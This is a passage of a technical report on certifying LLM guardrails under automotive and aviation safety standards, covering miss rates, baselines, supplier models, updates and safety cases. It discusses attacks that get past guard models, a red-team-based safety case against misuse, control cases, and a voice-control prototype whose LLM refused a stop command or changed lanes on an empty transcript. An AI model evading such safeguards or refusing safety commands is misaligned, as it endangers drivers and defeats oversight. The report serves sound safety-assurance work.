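Dewangan and Msahli multiply the layers' miss rates to estimate how often an attack would get through, and concede that the result is optimistic because it assumes the layers fail independently. None of the 500 attacks they spread over two messages succeeded, but that test is too small to support their conclusion that joint failures are rare. Their classifier missed 2% of attacks in a separate evaluation. If a tenth of those misses also got past every other layer, one attack in 500 would succeed on average, and there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 500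 attacks.

Even the benefit of the whole system is uncertain. In one place, the paper reports that three of 500 attacks succeeded against the unguarded models, a rate of 0.6%. By the zero-failure bound, the guarded system's result is also compatible with that rate. Elsewhere, the paper claims an improvement of 34 percentage points over an unguarded model on the same benchmark, but it does not explain the discrepancy. All the attacks in this test were synthetic.

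The three layers that Bensalem and colleagues propose do different jobs. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to check on residents in three rooms. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's authority and the house rules. The operational layer uses sensor data to remove from the plan a room where a medical procedure is taking place. The functional layer stops the robot when someone steps in front of it. Bensalem and colleagues call the design "assume-guarantee" because each layer guarantees the conditions that the next one assumes.

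The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so none is a backup for another. If each works 99% of the time, the chance that all three do is at least 99% + 99% + 99% − 200% = 97%, however their failures are related. If the failures were independent, it would be 97.03%. If the layers always failed together, it would be 99%, because fewer occasions would involve a failure. Shared causes of failure therefore make this system safer, although they make a pair of redundant guard models less safe.

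Those percentages are invented, and Bensalem and colleagues also use illustrative numbers for the robot. They list estimating real values as an open problem, partly because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. To reduce shared failures, they suggest controlling the robot's motion with a physical model that shares no parameters with the LLM. They also suggest using different LLMs in different layers, but acknowledge that leading LLMs share much of their training data.

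This architecture does not justify lowering any layer's integrity level. A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one that has a different job, so a layer that is the only protection against an ASIL B hazard must meet ASIL B itself. The user layer also still depends on interpreting the caregiver's words.

### Actions and free text

Pairing an LLM with an independent guardrail works when simple code can use facts that the LLM did not supply to decide whether an action is safe. The mirror rule meets this condition, and refusing the call leaves the car in a safe state. Engineers can develop the filter to B(B) and leave the primary model at QM(B), provided they also show that the primary model cannot delay or alter the filter.

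With free text, the guardrail has to interpret the same language as the primary model. A second guard model may still be worth adding because it can catch some of the first one's misses. But the team should claim only the joint miss rate it has measured, and should not use the second model to justify a lower ASIL without strong evidence that the two are independent. None of the studies above provides such evidence for two language models.

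A team can sometimes replace a check on meaning with one that code can do. For example, if a driver asks for the correct tyre pressure, the assistant could copy the number from a table for that car instead of generating it. A short program could then compare the number with the table before the assistant speaks.

The car may have another way to tell that the driver is nodding off, since many new cars detect drowsiness from steering or from a camera pointed at the driver's face. If that system raised an alarm, ordinary code could make the assistant recommend a stop, regardless of the two models' outputs. The detector would not replace the guard model, because it would miss drivers who mention being tired before their steering or face shows it. But it does not depend on the driver's wording or on the models' training text. In a simulator study, the team could count how many of the guard model's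 misses the detector catches.

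## Release, suppliers and updates

A test result describes one version of a guardrail. If an engineer changes the blocking threshold or a supplier replaces the model, the measured miss rate may no longer apply. Both standards therefore require the developer to freeze a version before release and to analyse every later change against it.

### What has to exist before release

The frozen version is a baseline, a recorded set of software and documents that nobody may change without a formal procedure. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists configuration management and change management among the processes that ISO 26262 covers. DO-178C has its own configuration management process.

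| | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the version | Baseline under configuration management | Configuration index, with instructions for building and loading the software |
| Known faults | The team resolves safety anomalies or justifies leaving them open | Problem reports, with a final summary of those still open |
| Independent check | Functional safety assessment, with more independence at higher ASILs | Conformity review by quality assurance staff; the authority may ask for any of the data |
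| Permission to release | The manufacturer decides | The authority approves the aircraft or equipment that contains the software |
| Later changes | Change request with an impact analysis | Change impact analysis |

Manufacturers often pay for an outside assessment, although ISO 26262 does not require a certificate. NVIDIA, for example, reports that its vehicle operating system, DriveOS 6.0, received ASIL D certification from the inspection company TÜV SÜD.

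A team cannot repair a guard model's misses one by one, so it needs to adapt its problem reports. It could group the misses by topic, such as remarks about heavy eyelids, and write one report per group rather than per miss. Each report would give the group's miss rate and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What belongs in the baseline

For a guardrail, the program code is only part of the baseline.

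| Item | What could happen if the team left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model with the same name makes different mistakes |
| Prompts | An extra sentence in an LLM judge's instructions alters its verdicts |
| Policy text | Labellers follow a later policy and mark the same reply differently |
| Thresholds | The same scores lead to different verdicts |
| Rule code and its tables | The rule filter permits a function that nobody assessed |
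| Inference software, settings and chip type | Rounding changes the scores near the threshold |
| Speech recognition software | The guard model receives different text for the same spoken words |
| Test data and labels | Nobody can repeat the measurement |

In DO-178C's conformity review, quality assurance staff confirm that engineers can regenerate the program and its data files from the archived source, according to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote for its own engineers. A guard model would often fail this check because random choices and rounding during training make it hard to produce identical weights twice. The archive therefore has to hold the weights, and reviewers can then confirm only that the car contains the archived file.

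A threshold is easier to control because the team can store it in a separate file as parameter data. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) explains the two DO-178C objectives that apply. At levels A to D, the team must show that every value in the file is correct and consistent with the others, and that the requirements define everything in it. At levels A to C, the team must also show that verification covered every element. A file with two thresholds can meet both objectives, but a file of weights cannot because nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight is.

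The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that manufacturers sometimes fill in such a file after certification, during production or maintenance, which raises the question of how they show that the values are correct. A carmaker that set a different threshold for each country would face the same question.

### One change to a threshold

Suppose the in-car assistant's guard model gives each reply a danger score between 0 and 1. The software blocks replies that score 0.60 or more. If a reply scores between 0.55 and 0.60, the software adds a suggestion to take a break. After release, the carmaker learns that drivers who mention heavy eyelids sometimes receive tips for staying awake. These replies score about 0.52, so an engineer proposes lowering the blocking threshold to 0.50.

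The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what a change impact analysis should cover. The entries below apply that list to this change.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released baseline | Guardrail version 3.2 |
| Problem report | Drivers with heavy eyelids receive tips for staying awake |
| New functions | None |
| Integrity level | Unchanged |
| Processes, tools and test environment | Unchanged |
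| Processor and interfaces | Unchanged |
| Configuration data | Blocking threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.50 |
| Requirements, design and code | The requirement that states the threshold changes; the code does not |

The check for consistent values shows that with blocking at 0.50 and the break suggestion at 0.55, the software would never add the suggestion, so the team has to lower the suggestion threshold too.

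Because the weights stay the same, every reply that the guard model blocked before will still score at least 0.60, so lowering the threshold to 0.50 cannot create a new miss. Only replies that score between 0.50 and 0.60 get a different verdict. If the team stored the scores from its last test, it can find these replies without running the model again.

Suppose the range contains 40 of the 10,000 hazardous test items and 90 of the 30,000 harmless ones. The miss rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. The fleet would then have 0.4 fewer misses and 3,000 more wrong blocks a day. Somebody should read all 90 newly blocked harmless items, because wrong blocks can be dangerous too. If some of them answer drivers asking how to pull over, the team should reject the change or handle those questions separately.

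Regression tests in the car then confirm that the software loads the new file and treats scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 correctly. If the team chose 0.50 by trying several thresholds on the same test items, it also needs new test items to support the 0.6% figure.

If the team retrained the model instead, the stored scores would be useless and the team would have to repeat the full test with new items.

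### Guard models from a supplier

ISO 26262 calls a generic component developed without knowledge of the final system a safety element out of context. The supplier has to assume the component's safety requirements and choose an ASIL. It states the assumed requirements and the conditions of use in a safety manual. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the buyer must compare both with the real system and, if they do not match, add safeguards or reject the component.

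For a guard model, an assumed requirement might be that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 pieces of unsafe advice to tired drivers. A condition of use might limit the length of the conversation. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually come with benchmark results and a description of their intended use, but these do not replace a safety manual. The carmaker could take over the supplier's job of writing the manual and gathering the evidence.

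Purchased components also contain functions that the buyer does not need. According to ZVEI, ISO 26262 allows these functions if the buyer can ensure that they stay deactivated. For example, a guard model may detect copyright violations as well as dangerous advice. The carmaker can ignore the copyright results, but it cannot deactivate the weights that produce them, because the model uses the same weights for all its categories.

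Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, an article built around one vendor's product, lists four options for reusable software: developing a component out of context, developing it for a particular vehicle system, qualifying an existing component, and arguing that a component is proven in use. The table applies the options for existing software to a guard model that the carmaker downloads and to one that a provider runs on its own servers.

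| Route | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety element out of context | Possible if someone supplies the manual and evidence | Possible only if the provider supplies them and freezes the version |
| Qualification of a software component | The team can test a fixed copy, but cannot review the weights | The results may lapse whenever the provider changes the service |
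| Proven in use | Needs a long record of the same version in similar use | Few records will belong to a single version |
| Previously developed software (DO-178C) | No earlier aviation approval to build on | No earlier aviation approval to build on |

The last row follows from how aviation reuses software. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an old approval can support a new installation if the software is unmodified, its level is high enough and its service record is acceptable. If that record includes safety problems, a plan to resolve them is needed first.

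Large open-source programs pose a similar problem. NVIDIA (2025) has presented an approach to qualifying Linux to ASIL B. Linux is much larger than the program that runs a guard model, but engineers can at least read its source code.

DO-178C also allows an applicant to argue from service history, and has separate sections on the history's relevance, its length and how the company collected reports of problems. A large fleet can most easily meet the condition on length. To support Lohn's approximate figure for ASIL B with 95% confidence, the company needs 30 million hours without a failure, which the fleet drives in 60 days. But a guard model with a 1% miss rate would miss about 60 hazardous requests in that time.

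The other conditions are harder to meet. Millions of conversations with an online chatbot provide little evidence about tired drivers speaking over road noise. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the guardrail missed nothing, since a driver who follows bad advice and arrives safely has nothing to report.

Hosted models can also change in ways the carmaker does not control. Providers commonly offer dated versions that a customer can pin (keep requesting by name), but later retire them. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, much longer than providers have usually kept a version available. Pinning may also fix only the weights, leaving the provider free to change its chips or inference software. A usable contract would have to require the provider to freeze the weights, chips and inference software, and to give enough notice of retirement for a full reassessment.

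The carmaker can check for unannounced changes to a hosted model by sending it the same requests every night. With 300 suitable requests, the carmaker has a 95% chance of noticing a change that flips one verdict in 100. The check would probably miss a change that flips one in 10,000, and drivers will have used the new version by the time the check detects any change. A hosted model also stops working when the car loses its connection. A fixed copy in the car is the better choice for a hazard with an ASIL.

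### Urgent patches

In the earlier example of an attack, 1,000 owners a day try a wording that always gets past the guard model. If retraining and reassessment take six weeks, 42,000 of these requests get through in the meantime. A patch within six hours would limit the number to about 250. But the patch would act on all 1 million daily requests. If it blocked another 1% of the harmless requests, drivers would have 10,000 more of them blocked each day.

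Aviation offers no exemption for security changes. The US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2022) says that anyone assessing a change to a certified aircraft type must also consider cybersecurity, which adds work.

The team can do much of this work before release. It could build a restricted mode, in which the assistant speaks only the 300 reviewed replies from the earlier example, and test it as part of the baseline. When an attack appears, the carmaker switches the fleet to this mode within hours and takes the full six weeks to retrain. The FAA's best practices specifically mention configuration data that activates or deactivates functions, and the team would already have analysed this switch. Drivers would lose free conversation for six weeks, which a company might accept for a serious hazard but probably not for every prank.

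Delivering an update carries its own risks. When engineers load software into an aircraft in service, the FAA expects protection against corrupted or partial loading, a way to verify the part number afterwards, and a mechanism that prevents loading during flight. A car could follow the same rules by installing a new guard model only while parked and checking its version before the next drive.

### Approving changes in advance

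The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

A plan for the assistant might allow any blocking threshold between 0.45 and 0.60, provided the false alarm rate stays below 1% and the guard model blocks no test question about stopping the car. It could also allow retraining on new phrasings if the retrained model passes a fresh set of 5,990 hazardous requests. Labelling such a set takes about 300 hours, so the team would have to prepare several in advance and use one for each retraining. A new base model would fall outside the plan and need a full assessment.

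No authority approves software under ISO 26262, so an independent assessor would have to accept the plan. Aviation offers a partial precedent: companies that still use their DO-178B processes on new projects may apply them to configuration data if the FAA accepted those processes on an earlier certified project. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets the same condition in Europe. That acceptance covers the company's method, but the company still has to produce evidence for each set of values.

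The approach suits guardrails because most of their updates resemble earlier ones. But the manufacturer has to foresee the type of change, and a new kind of attack may require one that is not in the plan.

### Staged release and field monitoring

A company can also send an update to a small part of the fleet first. One per cent of the fleet is 5,000 cars, which make 10,000 requests a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the guardrail wrongly blocks 50 of those requests. If the update doubled the rate, the team would see about 100 wrong blocks and could stop the release on the first day.

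A 30-day trial on 5,000 cars gives almost no evidence about whether an update has made the guard model less safe, because misses are too rare. The cars together receive about one hazardous request a day, so over the trial the team would expect 0.3 misses at a miss rate of 1%, and 0.6 if the update doubled that rate. Staged release does protect against crashes, overloaded computers and excessive blocking.

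The team learns more by running the new version silently beside the old one, which still makes the decisions, and comparing their verdicts on all 1 million daily requests. If the two disagree on 0.3% of requests, the team has 3,000 cases a day to review, which takes 50 hours at one minute each. The team can find requests that the old version blocks and the new one would let through, but not harmful requests that both let through.

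Random checks are also inefficient after release. Reviewers who read 10,000 allowed requests a day would find a miss about once every 100 days. It makes more sense to start from events that suggest something went wrong. Where drivers have agreed to recording, the team could review conversations from shortly before a crash, a complaint or an alarm from the car's drowsiness detector.

### Continuous delivery in car companies

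In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) studied how companies combine frequent updates with ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. They interviewed 12 industry professionals and researchers, then asked six more to evaluate their proposals. Some participants knew the specification, but their companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it.

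One participant said that a separate safety case for each of thousands of updates makes no sense, and that auditors generally accept evidence that the company is doing some of the work. The participant also claimed that nobody fully follows ISO 26262, although everybody says they do. This is one anonymous opinion, and two-thirds of the first group worked in Sweden, so the study cannot show how common the practice is. Still, the comments suggest that a guardrail team should not assume the ordinary process can already handle weekly releases.

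The thesis recommends checking conformance at fixed points in each development cycle and reducing the number of vehicle variants to test. It rates verification as suitable for a high degree of automation and validation for a medium degree, and recommends involving people in both. This division is workable for a guardrail. Computers can rerun the regression tests every night, and NVIDIA claims to run 2 million integration tests a day for its vehicle platform. People still have to label new requests and decide whether to accept a higher false alarm rate, and those steps will determine how long each cycle takes.

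### Tools used in development

Engineers also rely on software that never enters the car, such as compilers and test programs. A faulty tool can put an error into the product or hide an existing one. Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, explains that under ISO 26262 the team describes how it will use the tool, works out what could go wrong, assigns a tool confidence level (TCL), and gathers evidence about the tool itself if the level requires it.

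The TCL combines ratings for tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if an error in the tool cannot affect safety and TI2 if it can. Tool error detection ranges from TD1 to TD3, where TD1 means high confidence that the team would prevent or detect the error. A TI1 tool gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, depending on its detection rating.

Aviation uses DO-330, a companion to DO-178C with five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A tool that could insert an error into level A software needs TQL-1, the strictest, while one that could only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5.

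*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes how NVIDIA applied the ISO 26262 method to an LLM that reviews the software requirements of DriveOS for correctness, completeness, consistency and proper decomposition. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing the relevant documents by hand would mean checking tens of millions of pairs, which would take tens of thousands of working days. The LLM may flag a problem but cannot edit a requirement, and an engineer makes the decision.

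Di Miscio and Saracino divide the process into eight phases, of which five are deterministic, two are mixed and one depends mainly on the LLM. They tune the tool to miss as few defects as possible, accepting more false alarms. Since a missed defect could stay in the product, they rate tool impact as TI2. They rate tool error detection as TD1 because of safeguards in the tool, rules for using it and later development stages that should catch what it misses. They expect a tool confidence level of TCL1, provided nobody uses the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

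The presenters made this classification themselves, and most of it depends on the TD1 rating. The rating is reasonable as long as engineers review the requirements as carefully as they would without the tool. They may become less careful if the tool is usually right, a danger the presentation lists. NVIDIA could test this by planting defects in some requirements and comparing how many defects engineers find with and without the LLM's help.

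Guardrail developers can classify their own tools in the same way. An LLM that labels test conversations could hide an error by marking a dangerous reply as harmless, so its impact is TI2. TD1 is defensible if people also label every item independently, but probably not if they check only one item in ten.

A guardrail in the product cannot use this classification, because a low TCL depends on somebody catching the error before release. When the assistant's guard model misses a dangerous reply, the driver hears it within seconds. The guard model therefore needs an ASIL for the hazard it controls. A team that used the same LLM to label the test data and to guard the assistant would need both analyses, and its test results would be misleading. If the LLM wrongly classified tips for staying awake as harmless, it would make the same error when labelling the test set and when guarding the assistant,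 so the test would record no miss.

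## Newer standards and safety cases

ISO 26262 and DO-178C give developers no way to trace a requirement into a neural network's weights, so automotive and aviation committees have been writing separate documents for components that learn from data. Most of these documents are still drafts, and only some cover language models. They rely less on evidence about code and more on evidence about data, and someone has to explain why that evidence is enough, in what engineers call a safety case.

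### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. This one builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers AI components in series-production vehicles.

The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety goals and then derives requirements for the data. For the invented assistant's guard model, one data requirement might be 200 conversations, recorded at motorway noise levels, in which a passenger says the driver is tired. The developer checks the data for gaps that could lead to harm, tests the trained model, monitors it in service and argues that the evidence is sufficient.

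Language models fall within this scope, but Feakins and colleagues find that ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment, its term for AI behaviour that matches human values and expectations. Its suggested methods include adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, value specification and reward modelling.

A carmaker that buys access to a closed model can use only some of these methods. It can test the model, since that requires only the model's answers. The supplier mostly controls reward modelling, which uses people's preferences to steer training. Value specification is usually limited to a system prompt. Feakins and colleagues repeat other researchers' comparison of such instructions to "a fox guarding the henhouse", because the model itself has to enforce them.

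### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a companion to IEC 61508 for AI. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. In the assistant's project, these are the guard model, the primary model behind its rule filter, and any LLM that labels the test data.

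TR 5469 also defines the technology classes that the draft of IEC 61508 uses. AI belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can name further methods that would give it the properties it needs, and to class III if nobody can name such methods. A guard model that only has to recognise tired drivers might reach class II with a good policy and enough test data. A guard model for unrestricted conversation looks more like class III because nobody can list what it has to recognise.

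ISO/IEC is turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI describes the series as applying to all types of AI unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. The series also includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety, which matters for any guardrail that reads text from strangers.

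### Learning assurance at EASA

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains that new guidance is needed because engineers can rarely describe a learned system's behaviour in full by refining requirements step by step, and because the system's performance depends heavily on its data. EASA's main remedy is learning assurance, which it developed further in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* in March 2024.

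The developer first declares an operational domain, the conditions in which the system should work, and then shows that the data are correct, complete and representative of those conditions. After training, the developer tests the model on data it has not seen, and then again on the hardware that will run it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online summary of the latest issue's opening chapters, describes the process as W-shaped, with one V for data and learning and a second for implementation.

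The same summary reports that EASA treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer cannot show which requirement led to a verdict, but can show that the request fell within the tested conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives these operating conditions for the model in a collision-avoidance system from a description of the intended operation and a breakdown of its functions.

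For a guard model, the proxy works only if the system can detect when it has left the tested conditions. The in-car assistant could detect an untested language, loud road noise or an unusually long conversation, and switch to its reviewed replies. But it could not detect that a driver had hinted at sleepiness in an untested way, because that would require recognising the hint, which is the guard model's task.

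EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its non-binding concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to the online summary, LLMs are also now in scope, but developers may use off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical the function is.

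Two ideas in the summary apply to guardrails. In "delegated oversight", an independent system takes over a person's job of monitoring a highly automated system, much as a guardrail monitors an LLM. Under "net safety benefit", EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A flight-deck guard model might then drop from level C to level D, where Dmitriev and colleagues think a frozen network can meet every DO-178C objective. But the applicant would first have to prove the benefit, which would require a convincing estimate of how often the guard model fails.

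Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

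### ARP6983/ED-324

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the aviation industry's own document, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it by June 2026, but that the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

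The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure it as a single unit and use conventional methods for everything around it. In the assistant, the constituent would contain the guard model and the code that prepares the conversation for that model.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based, with thresholds and an accepted amount of error. This allows for a permitted miss rate, which DO-178C does not. The presentation also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a guard model, these ideas are compatible if the requirement itself includes the permitted error rate. A model that misses one dangerous reply in 3,000 would then be correct under a requirement that permits one in 2,000.

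The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. The highest permitted level is DAL C, so a guardrail against wrong advice about ice on the wings, which could need level A, is out of scope whatever its design. Information security is also out of scope, although EUROCAE plans a separate report on it.

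It is unclear whether the committee would accept a guard model fine-tuned from an LLM on labelled examples as supervised learning, because the LLM was first trained to predict words in unlabelled text. A small classifier trained from scratch on labelled conversations would qualify more easily. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027 but lists none on language models.

The table applies the four main documents to three kinds of guardrail.

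| Document | Rule filter | Small classifier trained on labelled conversations | Guard model fine-tuned from an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not needed; ISO 26262 applies | In scope | In scope, but the carmaker may lack evidence about the original training data |
| Draft TS 22440 | In scope as a conventional function protecting against AI | In scope | In scope; class II or III |
| EASA, Proposed Issue 03 | Not needed; DO-178C applies | In scope | Possibly, for less critical functions |
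| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Not needed; DO-178C applies | In scope up to DAL C | Unclear |

A developer who wants to reduce regulatory doubt therefore has a reason to choose the small classifier, even if a fine-tuned LLM would catch more dangerous replies. The standards could encourage a less effective guardrail, unless the developer can also show that the simpler model catches enough of them.

### How a safety case works

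The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes this definition.

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The developer splits it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence, such as a test record, can support each one. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the claim is that a guard model misses at most one dangerous reply in 2,000, the evidence might be 5,990 tests without a miss. The argument would include the zero-failure bound and reasons to think the tests resemble real use.

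*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case for AI. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing, and a control case is an argument that safeguards will stop it. The carmaker can make an inability case for the mirror hazard if it removes mirror control from the functions the assistant may call, but it needs a control case if it keeps that function and adds a rule filter.

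In checklist compliance, an assessor confirms that the developer carried out each required activity. This is quicker than assessing a safety case and makes projects easier to compare. However, the reasons why those activities should make the product safe may not be written down, and Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct them for DO-178C. A team could complete a checklist item for statement coverage even if its guard model had random weights. In a safety case, the team would have to explain how the coverage figure supports the claim that the guardrail blocks dangerous advice.

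Developers can combine prescribed activities with a safety case. ISO 26262 requires both. DO-178C does not generally require a safety case, but it mentions an assurance case, a similar structured argument, as one way to justify an alternative method. A guard model's developer could use that provision, because most of the evidence about the model's weights would be an alternative to the evidence DO-178C expects.

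### A safety case for the assistant

Suppose the team's main claim is that, in one car model with guardrail version 3.2, neither the assistant's mirror commands nor its advice to sleepy drivers creates an unacceptable risk of injury. Claim 1 below covers the mirror commands. Claims 2 to 6 are all needed to cover the advice.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant cannot fold the mirrors while the car is moving | Code review, boundary tests, and an analysis showing that the primary model cannot delay or alter the rule filter |
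| 2. The policy separates dangerous advice from safe advice correctly | Review by sleep researchers; a driving-simulator study |
| 3. The test labels follow the policy | Agreement between three labellers |
| 4. For requests like those in the test, the guard model misses at most one dangerous reply in 2,000 | 5,990 tests without a miss |
| 5. The test requests resemble those that sleepy drivers will make (weakest step) | Comparison with recorded requests |
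| 6. Customers' cars run the tested version | Comparison of the installed files with the archive |

The fifth claim is the weakest because real examples are scarce. At two requests a day from sleepy drivers, the fleet produces 60 a month. If the guard model handles all 60 correctly, the zero-failure bound supports a miss rate of at most about 1 in 20. The team claims a rate a hundred times lower, and the only support for the difference is the resemblance between written tests and real requests.

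A year of recording would produce 730 requests and support a claim of about 1 in 240. Even that figure is optimistic if the team finds sleepy drivers by searching the requests the guard model blocked, since this would leave out every request the model missed. The car's drowsiness detector could help the team find some of the missed requests.

The team could lower its claim to what the real requests support and rely more on the drowsiness detector. Or it could keep the target of 1 in 2,000 and state that the figure depends on a judgement about the tests. An assessor could then question that judgement, which is harder when the test report gives only the figure.

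### A case built on attackers' effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) sketches a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a particular large-scale harm above a set threshold. The case deals with people who deliberately seek dangerous help, so a miss rate measured on ordinary requests would provide little evidence about that claim.

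In the safety case sketched by Clymer and colleagues, the developer pays a red team to act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards, and records how much effort they need. It enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many real attackers would persist for that long and how much the assistant would help them. The developer repeats the estimate after release so it can respond when the risk rises. The sketch allows one month for the response, but Clymer and colleagues call that figure an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer would need.

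A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the steps connect. Suppose 100 people a year want the assistant's help with an attack, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding if they get it. With no safeguards, the developer would expect ten successful attacks a year. The red team needs 200 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only three of the 100 people would spend that long trying, so the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.3 a year.

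This is a better measure for attacks than a fixed test set, because the red team can adapt as a real attacker would. But the answer depends on an estimate of how persistent people will be, which is difficult to test. If ten people, rather than three, would work for 200 hours, the expected number of attacks is 1, more than three times as high. And if someone posts a working prompt online, the next attacker needs minutes instead of 200 hours, so the estimate is out of date until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

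For the in-car assistant, this method would suit owners who try to trick the guard model for fun, but not tired drivers, who aren't trying to get past it. The carmaker would need two arguments, one based on the guard model's miss rate in accidental cases and one based on the effort a deliberate attack takes.

### A case that its researchers left incomplete

Feakins and colleagues applied a safety argument to Talk2Drive, the voice-control prototype discussed earlier for its delays and refused stop command. They start from a claim about the LLM-controlled feature within the vehicle and focus on one hazardous event, delayed steering. One branch of the argument deals with delay caused by value misalignment, and the other with latency. The misalignment branch requires the developer to select a suitable model, evaluate it and add guardrails.

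The tests also compared each LLM's choice of command with Talk2Drive's keyword rules. GPT-5.2 agreed with the rules in 21 of 30 cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 17, and the other two models fell in between. The rules are crude, so agreement with them does not measure accuracy. For example, the keyword rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" by selecting a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues treat the disagreements as cases to examine for hazards.

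Speech recognition caused some of the most worrying cases. It got 9% to 17% of words wrong on average, depending on the test run. When the speaker said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the software gave Claude Opus 4.5 an empty transcript, and the model still chose to change lanes to the left. In another run, the software reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you". Given that transcript, Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose to stop, as the other models did with better transcripts.

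A simple guardrail could refuse every command that follows an empty or badly garbled transcript. It would have prevented the lane change, but probably also the stop. A better rule would depend on the action and the road, since stopping may be a safe default at a junction but not on a motorway. This example suggests that a safety monitor's requirements are difficult even when its code would be short, which may be why the researchers leave the monitor in their argument incomplete.

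Thirty commands are enough to disprove a claim that the system never changes lanes without an instruction. The latency branch also fails for most models tested, though the researchers note that a developer could reuse the argument for smaller or faster models.

Researchers also found a gap in the evidence carmakers hold. Carmakers are used to following a component from data collection to testing, but they control neither the data nor the training of an LLM they buy. This makes evidence from outside the model, gathered through monitoring and tests in the vehicle, more important to the safety case. The same gap exists when a developer buys a guard model.

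### Whether the process reduces failures

Adopting any of these standards takes a guardrail team a great deal of work, and there is little direct evidence of how much that work improves safety. Graydon and Holloway's 2015 workshop report, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, raised this problem and compared relying on an untested standard to running an experiment without planning to collect the results.

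It is hard to tell how much DO-178C has contributed to aviation's safety record. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and it has rarely contributed to a fatal accident. Graydon and Holloway accept that this record is excellent, and defenders of the standard can point to it. But airlines also have trained crews, redundant equipment and thorough accident investigations, and the companies that follow DO-178C tend to employ experienced engineers. It is even harder to credit ISO 26262 for safety in cars if the anonymous participant in Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's study is right that nobody fully follows it.

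Serious failures are also too rare for easy comparisons. Suppose a group of manufacturers that follows a standard has one serious software failure in ten years, and a group of the same size that does not follow it has three. If the groups were equally safe, the chance of four failures splitting at least that unevenly would still be five in eight.

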